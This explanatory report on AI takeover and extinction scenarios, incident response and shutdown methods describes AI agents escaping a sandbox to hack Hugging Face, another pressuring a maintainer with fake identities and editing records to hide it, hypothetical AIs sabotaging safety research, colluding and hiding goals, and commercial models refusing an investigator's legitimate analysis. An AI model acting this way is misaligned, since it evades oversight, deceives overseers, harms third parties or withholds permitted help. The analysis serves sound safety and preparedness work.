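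Meanwhile, the systems look for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference. A human ally could rent it to make it look like an ordinary business. The systems could also fake a company's records to make its servers appear to be doing their assigned work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

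Karnofsky thinks restricting AI to a few computers would not remove the danger. If computing power were plentiful elsewhere, a single escaped system could break into servers, copy itself and recruit people to rent more servers. It would face little competition from other AI systems for that computing power.

### Predictions of extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect developers to build AI far more intelligent than people and think it would kill everyone. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers rather than writing out its goals, so it may end up with goals nobody chose. It could understand what its developers wanted and still do something else. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed the book, repeats Yudkowsky's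 point that people can know evolution favours having as many children as possible and still not want to.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how such an AI would win. They point out that a beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI system starts with no territory, factories or soldiers of its own. A champion who gives up a queen and both rooks can lose to a much weaker player.

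Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a takeover in much more detail. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario has two endings, and in the one where the United States keeps racing China, events run as follows:

1. In September 2027 a fictional American company runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.
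2. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.
3. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. It avoids an open coup, because people could probably still switch it off.
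4. In 2028 Agent-5 and China's leading AI agree to support each other against humans.
5. The United States builds robots in large numbers with Agent-5's help. Once there are enough of them, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone, according to *AI 2027*'s own summary.

Agent-5 gains influence by giving useful advice, trading favours and lobbying well, not by hypnotising anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist.

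Scenarios like this make an argument easier to examine, but they are not evidence that the events will happen. Each added step makes the whole sequence less likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In their other ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

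Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares, and *AI 2027* differ over how intelligent the AI would be, but their arguments share five main premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that match or surpass skilled people at most work done on a computer.
2. Those systems run in great numbers, at great speed or both.
3. Many of them pursue goals that conflict with people's, and they cooperate.
4. They hide this until they are likely to win.
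5. They turn their advantage with software into control of weapons, factories or governments.

If all five premises were true, AI could defeat states. Extinction would also require the AI systems to kill everyone instead of ruling people, using their labour or leaving some of them alone. Karnofsky assumes the third premise to examine what would follow, so his post cannot show that a takeover is likely.

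### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND started their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by examining whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

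Vermeer's team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI system launched every nuclear warhead. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads in total, which is too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires from the explosions would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. This finding is little evidence about whether AI could defeat states, because a far smaller attack could still destroy a government.

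Disease was a more plausible threat. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of a world population of about 8.2 billion would leave a large number of survivors:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 people

Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attack would have to kill more than 99.99994% of the population. The survivors' prospects would also depend on how they were distributed. If 99.99% of people died in every place, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might struggle to find food or another person. An island that the disease never reached would be much better off, even with a smaller population.

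The RAND team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but would still have difficulty reaching communities that had cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

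The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report still found it unclear how AI would help anyone do this.

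Keeping such production secret would be difficult. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that air measurements showed new emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned industrial gas. An attacker would have to release 300 million tonnes, more than 20,000 times that annual amount. But the CFC-11 emissions had begun around 2012, so scientists took several years to establish what was happening, and governments then had to find the factories.

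The team also considered attacks that combine these methods. A disease would not need to be quite so lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the survivors, and a small remaining population could die out in the next natural disaster. Leaving 820,000 survivors therefore would not guarantee that humanity lasted. But a combined attacker would need to control more systems, and people would have more chances to discover the attack.

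Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them. The last column below applies the same requirements to defeating states, which RAND did not study.

| RAND's requirement | Extinction | Defeat of states |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of causing extinction | Needed | Not needed, since any goal that governments obstruct could lead to conflict |
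| Control of key physical systems | Needed | Needed, unless people with weapons obey the AI |
| Human help, and concealment | Needed until the AI can act alone | Help needed, perhaps permanently; secrecy needed mainly at the start |
| Survival without people | Needed to finish the attack | Not needed while people maintain the equipment |

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve disease monitoring, all of which would also protect people from human attackers.

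The study examined only methods that people already understand. An AI system more intelligent than its designers might find another method, so the study cannot rule out extinction. But the possibility of an unknown method is no reason to think extinction is likely.

### Whether AI could take control first

Critics of the RAND study object that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed roughly 1,000 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI system might likewise frighten governments into surrendering. Once in control, it could kill people over any length of time and by any method, including ordering some of them to kill others.

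The critics are right that RAND set a much higher bar than defeat. But their argument assumes that the AI gains control, which is the step in dispute. The death toll in Rotterdam doesn't measure the force Germany needed to win. Germany had bombers over the city and an invading army that could enforce the surrender. An AI system would need machines or obedient people to do the same. German rule also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. To have unlimited time, an AI system would have to ensure that no outside power could free the people it ruled.

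If an AI system gained lasting control everywhere, RAND's calculations would not be very reassuring, because survivors could no longer hide and wait. The likelihood of extinction therefore depends heavily on how likely AI is to defeat states.

Yudkowsky and Soares would also dispute RAND's first requirement. They argue that an AI system could cause extinction as a side effect of taking land and energy for its own purposes, much as people have wiped out other species without meaning to. RAND's position is convincing for the methods it studied, since nobody would make hundreds of millions of tonnes of greenhouse gas by accident, but less so for a world in which AI already runs most of industry and no one can overrule it.

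### How quickly AI could gain power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeover. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and spreading those products through society. Products spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators want evidence of safety. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give people time to add controls.

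Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it. The care home's agent could be highly capable and still harmless to residents if its login only let it read the boiler's temperature. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures to stop superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

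Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. Such a forecast can be right about the most likely future and still be little help in judging an unlikely disaster. They also reject "fast takeoff", in which AI improves too quickly for society to react, so they do not try to show that their defences would work in one.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly or that strict speed limits will hold back its progress. It also denies that outside controls are enough if a system's goals are wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI similar to earlier technologies. Its policy advice is partly compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since it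 also opposes slowing work on defence.

Evidence on how quickly institutions change is mixed. Many waterworks still have not replaced weak passwords, but the Pentagon decided within a few years of the first popular chatbots to offer AI to about 3 million staff. Institutional caution may therefore offer the least protection in armed forces, where competition is fierce and a mistake could do the most damage.

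In some scenarios, an AI system bypasses slow institutions by inventing nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that build things molecule by molecule. In a 2003 exchange with the engineer Eric Drexler, the chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place individual atoms as planned. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. The example of cells shows that molecular construction is possible in some form, but not that an AI system could quickly design machines that work outside cells and overpower armies.

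Faster thinking would shorten the design work more than the experiments. *AI 2027* describes a similar limit in AI research. In its scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 15 million people, but progress is only about 50 times as fast because they have to wait for computers to run experiments. Experiments with physical materials are often harder to speed up than those on a computer. Karnofsky's argument does not depend on nanotechnology, however, so rejecting nanotechnology makes the fastest scenarios less plausible but does not refute his argument.

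### Survival without human workers

An AI system that killed its human workers would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts. According to RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The power would probably fail first, because a gas-fired power station needs a working pipeline and someone has to repair the power lines after a storm. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could run for longer.

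Computers also break down. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 models on a cluster of about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. A data centre might therefore keep working for a while without people, but software cannot replace a burnt-out chip. If 10% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would still work after ten years (0.9^10).

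Making new chips would be much harder than keeping old ones running. A chip factory needs extremely pure materials and specialised machines, which depend on mines, chemical plants and transport. Robots would have to do all this work, repair one another and build more robots. Today's small fleet of humanoids could not do nearly this much. But an AI system could replace the economy gradually if it had enough working equipment to last until its robots could build the rest.

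In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks only after people have built the robots it needs to sustain itself. This makes the scenario more coherent but also gives people longer to notice the danger or install controls that the AI cannot change. Companies have good reason to build robots that can run mines and factories, whether or not an AI system encourages it. AI's lack of self-sufficiency therefore protects people now but may not do so permanently.

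An AI system's need for human workers would offer much less protection against defeat than against extinction. Human rulers depend on the people they govern, and an AI system could too. Engineers might keep its power stations running because their families relied on the same electricity, or because they feared punishment. They could also strike or sabotage the equipment, so the AI would have to bargain with them or keep them under control.

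### Secrecy and human cooperation

In RAND's analysis, an AI system would have to hide its actions long enough to succeed, while *AI 2027* describes how one might succeed even after people discover warning signs. In that scenario, researchers find evidence against Agent-4 and a newspaper publishes it, but officials keep the system running because the evidence is inconclusive and they fear losing to China. Better detection would help only if someone were willing to act on an uncertain warning.

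Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but he notes that civil wars have them too, and people can still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning together. One weakness of the comparison is that rebels can meet where the government cannot watch, while AI systems that run on a company's servers may leave records of their messages. But if the same systems also manage the company's security, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, people cannot fully trust those records.

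A secret human conspiracy that needs many accomplices is very hard to sustain because they all have to keep quiet. This is less of an obstacle to a plan that people carry out openly because they think it benefits them. In *AI 2027*, the workers who build robots have no secret to reveal, since their government ordered the robots. An AI system could gain a great deal of power this way without recruiting any traitors.

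Organisations can limit their dependence on one adviser. Another RAND paper suggests requiring several people to cooperate before anyone can bypass an important control, because even a very persuasive AI might not convince all of them. An AI with a 30% chance of convincing each of four people would convince all four less than 1% of the time (0.3^4) if their decisions were independent. But their decisions would not be independent if they all consulted the same AI system, read the same summary and feared the same enemy.

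### Whether defenders would have comparable AI

A common objection to takeover scenarios is that people would have powerful AI on their side too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that the AI 2027 scenario expects medicine to cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet leaves people almost defenceless against a biological weapon. He argues that if one side has such technology, we should ask what happens when the other side has it too. He suggests that the world's second-strongest AI could equip buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps. He says that a full biological war involving AI would still be extremely dangerous.

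Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answers him in the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular attack, given careful preparation. But in *AI 2027* no such AI exists, because the most capable systems all have the wrong goals and work together. He adds that these systems could fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them.

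The AI researcher Tom Davidson is more hopeful that people would notice. Employees could ask human experts for the 50 best ideas for defence and compare them with the AI's own list. An obvious omission would be suspicious, and the developer could train the system to stop leaving things out. Davidson concedes that a company would probably not put in this much effort. Kokotajlo doubts that employees could tell deliberate sabotage from an honest difference in priorities, or persuade their managers to act on what they found.

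Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind a defender could safely be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive during very rapid progress. Davidson replies that six months matters little if either side needs years to build factories, robots and other physical equipment. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects making a system safe to delay its developer by more than that. If he is right, the safest AI would tend not to be the strongest.

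An attacker could also benefit if there are several AI systems. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries offers no protection if their AI systems side with one another against people. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thinks hostile systems would have good reason to join forces and divide what they won. A third participant in the discussion suggests that one of them might do better by helping people in return for a larger share. Others doubt that people could enforce such a deal with a far more intelligent partner. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that one trustworthy system would not be enough, because every later system would also have to be safe, or existing systems would have to stop any that were not.

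Yudkowsky questions whether people would use AI for defence in time. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some chatbots appear to encourage. Defenders do sometimes act first, as the Microsoft-led team did when it repaired DNA screening tools, but that took ten months.

In response to these arguments, Kokotajlo accepts that reality would probably be less tidy than *AI 2027*, and that "a messy war" could replace the scenario's single biological attack. He still thinks people would be in a grim position if the first superintelligent AI had deceived both its developer and the US government. But a long war would differ from sudden extinction because some states might keep fighting after others fell, and survivors would have time to cut power to data centres, repair defences or build a better AI of their own.

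## Recognising an AI-caused emergency and deciding who responds

People can fight back against a rogue AI only once they recognise that one is causing the damage. Suppose residents of six care homes in one city scald themselves on the same morning. Each manager sees a single accident, and the hospital sees a few burns among its other patients. An organised response would involve five steps:

1. Notice unusual activity. A nurse, a boiler company or a monitoring program spots that the cases have something in common.
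2. Establish that an AI is acting. Investigators search the boilers' logs for signs of an agent, such as commands that arrive faster than a person could type.
3. Find who runs it. They trace the commands to a computer, and the computer to a person, company or government.
4. Judge the danger. They work out whether the agent is still active, what else it can reach and whether it has copied itself.
5. Assign command. One person or agency takes charge of deciding what to disconnect, whom to warn and whether to call in the police or armed forces.

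These steps overlap in practice. The homes have to make the water safe before anyone knows who heated it, and someone has to be in charge while the investigation continues. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery. It argues that the response should still work when detection and verification go badly, because some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions.

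### Why an AI attack can look like a human one

An AI agent can get into a network with the same stolen passwords and software flaws that spies and criminals use. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The SANS Internet Storm Center's analysis of the breach, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, concluded that the attacker used existing methods with new speed and autonomy.

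A victim may be able to tell from the speed of the actions that a machine is carrying them out. Hugging Face, for example, recorded more than 17,000 actions within a few days. But speed does not show who started the machine or why. The victim would see much the same commands whether a criminal gang, a hostile state or a developer that had lost control was running the same model.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model was behind it. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

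Investigators can also trace an attack to the wrong party. The agents had taken over an unprotected program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and launched much of the attack from there. An investigator who traced the commands back one step would have reached that innocent customer. A government could exploit this difficulty by ordering an attack and blaming an escaped AI.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

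OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, where an internal store supplied the software packages they needed. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the store, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
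| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store, which stopped working | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the store offline, blocked the flaw and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet by another route and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
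| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Set off another alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, and found login details stolen from Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's main systems. OpenAI's staff had noticed the activity and knew that AI agents were responsible and who ran them, but misjudged the danger. Even after the store failed in July, the managers handling incidents did not see why the agents' messages to one another mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

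The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the login details OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and had seen the address of OpenAI's software store in the attack. OpenAI told the public about the attack on 21 July.

It took longer to establish that the danger was over. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the prototype's family of models, but six days later they found another version still running.

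Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI's own report. The company had little reason to invent mistakes, but it may have missed or left out others.

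Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It used a language model to sort security alerts, then used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it said would usually take days. Commercial models refused to analyse the malicious code because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack. A hospital or waterworks would need the computers and staff to run one.

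### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had an incident of its own later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of a security test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a project maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

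On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI was relying on general security monitoring and had no system designed to watch the test as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, the activity might have gone unnoticed for longer.

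AISI could act quickly because it had started the agents on its own computers and already knew that an AI was acting and who ran it. Hugging Face learned who ran its attackers about a week after the attack ended. Like Hugging Face, a utility or hospital would usually not know at first who ran its attackers.

### Whether the agents rebelled

Neither incident looks like a rebellion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

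AISI likewise concluded that its agents had been trying to complete their task. It had given them open internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible within the rules. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a genie granting a wish in a way its owner did not want. On this view, the fault lies with people who failed to set clear limits.

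That explanation fits AISI's incident better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had set a limit by blocking internet access, and its agents found a way around the block. At AISI, too, agents sometimes went beyond the test even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI does not know to what extent the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real. Concealment delays an investigation whether the agent is hiding a plan for conquest or an attempt to cheat on a test.

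*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes that the people responsible for an AI system have lost control of an operation if they can't prevent, interrupt or contain the system's unauthorised actions before those actions do unacceptable harm. This test does not depend on motive. If the records are missing or unreliable, nobody knows whether they have control, and the article advises them to reduce the system's permissions until they know they do.

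By this standard, OpenAI lost control between 8 and 13 July, because its staff did not interrupt the attack. The advice about uncertain evidence would have been useful on 27 June, when staff let the test continue. But a company that followed it by stopping work after every strange alert would rarely finish a test, and a power company that switched off an AI system it depended on could cause the outage it feared.

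### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The Hugging Face case involved two American companies that had every reason to cooperate. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier writes that the breach would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

RAND examined a deadlier version of this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs in which participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

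The story opened with a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players chose a response, the story moved forward a week, and the organisers revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

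The players' choices before this announcement depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to quickly stop China from using the crisis to move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down computer networks and keep the agents from spreading. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that would ideally include China.

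The United States could hardly mobilise against China and exchange information with it at the same time. Chinese officials would be unlikely to share information about their networks with a country that was mobilising against them, and if China was the attacker, American officials who shared information would be helping it. The wrong choice could start a war with an innocent country or give a guilty one more time. Fear of another attack made players favour more aggressive action, which is more dangerous when there is little evidence of who was responsible.

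Some actions made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but did not know which those were or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. They also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis.

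Small exercises like this are good at revealing missing tools and plans, but they cannot show how likely a crisis is or how a real government would act. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and one run had only one official among its 12 participants. Nobody played China, so the exercise could not show whether China would cooperate. It also did not test whether investigators could identify the attacker, because the organisers supplied the answer.

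RAND's exercise also could not measure how much a particular piece of evidence affects decisions. Unlike the International Crisis War Game, it used essentially the same story each time, with small changes to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, which could show how much that ability helps.

### National plans and proposals

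Governments could act more easily if they had agreed in advance what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no shared framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It recommends common criteria for detecting such incidents, regular exercises at AI companies and protection for employees who report dangers, but these proposals do not give any agency the power to act.

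The table below separates existing arrangements from proposals. The entries on China, the European Union and the American states draw on *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The proposals come from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by the American think tank CNAS, and *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by two staff members of the charity Good Ancestors.

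| Arrangement | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| China's National Emergency Response Plan | In force since February 2025 | Lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| China's emergency guidelines for generative AI | Guidance issued in September 2025 | Defines four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Gives developers two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
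| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents |
| A lead US agency for AI risks | Proposed by CNAS in November 2025 | Would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of coordination |
| An Australian AI crisis plan | Proposed in Open Forum | Would settle in advance who can restrict, pause or isolate an AI system |

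China may be less ready for an AI crisis than Open Forum suggests when it calls China the only country with a national plan for one. The plan lists AI among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention, while the detailed guidelines are for companies that provide generative AI. Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese rules concentrate on harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to decide in advance how to respond if a model proves dangerous.

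Australia has a general framework for crises and a separate plan for cyberattacks. The Open Forum article argues that the cyber plan fits AI badly, because it covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. An AI system that teaches someone to make a biological weapon affects none of these. Using the wrong plan could put the wrong minister in charge and leave AI companies and data centre operators out of the first meeting.

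A separate AI plan has its own weakness, because officials may not know for days that an AI is involved. In the care home example, doctors and boiler engineers would have to act long before anyone could confirm that an AI had changed the settings. It would be safer to choose who leads at first by the type of harm, with health officials leading on an outbreak and cyber specialists on a computer break-in. Either should be able to call in AI experts at once. The government could change the leader later if the evidence pointed to a rogue AI.

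The United States already divides responsibility for major cyberattacks. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation and the Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems. CNAS found in 2025 that a few companies held most of the technical expertise on advanced AI and that the government was trying to catch up. It recommended holding regular exercises with AI companies and updating the government's cyber response manuals. Hugging Face reported the July breach to law enforcement, but the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. According to the public record, two companies did most of the attribution.

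Britain uses one central system for all major emergencies. A single department normally takes the lead, and ministers meet in COBR, a committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, when several departments have to act together. The National Cyber Security Centre can help with a serious cyberattack, and AISI can examine the models, though it is not a regulator. AISI responded quickly in July, but it was containing its own test, so its response is weak evidence of how Britain would handle an agent running on someone else's computers. Gruetzemacher cites a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on gaps in the government's arrangements for loss of control.

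Reporting deadlines help only once a developer knows about an incident. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way, so it could not have reported it then. The rules also place the duty to report on developers, but the first people to see an emergency may be nurses, engineers or the staff of a company under attack.

### Communication between the United States and China

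In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted a private channel to China on rogue AI, set up before a crisis so that officials on both sides would already understand the danger. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but no publicly known emergency has tested it yet.

A communication channel between states helps only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined. An emergency caused by a rogue AI might leave less time to overcome such a refusal than the balloon incident did. The players in one run also feared that the AI would have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the channel would need equipment that does not depend on the public network.

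Officials would also need a reason to believe what they heard, because a government would deny ordering an attack whether it had ordered it or lost control of an AI. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that comparing records would work better than exchanging denials. Each company held information, such as the stolen login details, that the other could check against its own records, and the match showed that they were investigating the same attack. American and Chinese investigators could do the same, but they would have to decide beforehand which records to share, since server logs can also reveal military secrets.

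## Shutting the system down, from one data centre to the whole internet

A manager who suspects a care home's AI agent of overheating the water can cancel its login to the boiler within a minute. That ends the danger if the agent has no other way in. If it has also stolen an engineer's password, or if copies of it are running on other computers, someone will have to shut off more than that one account. Each wider shutdown also cuts off services that people depend on.

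How to shut a system down depends on where its model is running. A model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn inputs into outputs. An agent can spread simple programs across hundreds of hacked machines while the model that directs them stays in its developer's data centre. In that case the developer can stop the model, although some of the programs may keep following their last instructions. If the agent has copied the weights to computers elsewhere, the developer can no longer shut it down without help from others.

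A large model's weights could plausibly take up one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second and about nine days at ten megabits per second. Developers can therefore slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves their networks, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do this. The copy would also need enough powerful chips to run on.

The times in the table are rough estimates.

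| Measure | Who can do it | How quickly | What else stops | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | The account's owner or the developer | Seconds to minutes | Work that relies on the account | Unaffected |
| Stop a model | The developer or the cloud company running it | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model | Survive if they have their own weights |
| Cut power to a data centre | The site's operator, or a power company with the operator's help | Minutes, or days if the operator refuses | Services for the site's other customers | Survive |
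| Isolate a network | The organisation's own engineers | Minutes to hours | Email, remote control and payments | Survive, inside and outside the network |
| Restrict the internet | Governments and network companies | Under an hour in some countries | Banking, communications and many public services | Survive, but cannot coordinate as easily |
| Destroy hardware | Armed forces | Hours to days | Everything at the site, permanently | Survive |

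### Revoking access and stopping a model

Government restrictions can end access to a model quickly, and for more people than they cover. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

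Stopping a model completely is harder than locking out its users. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. Vox adds that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. Staff also have to find every running version, and OpenAI at first missed one after the Hugging Face breach.

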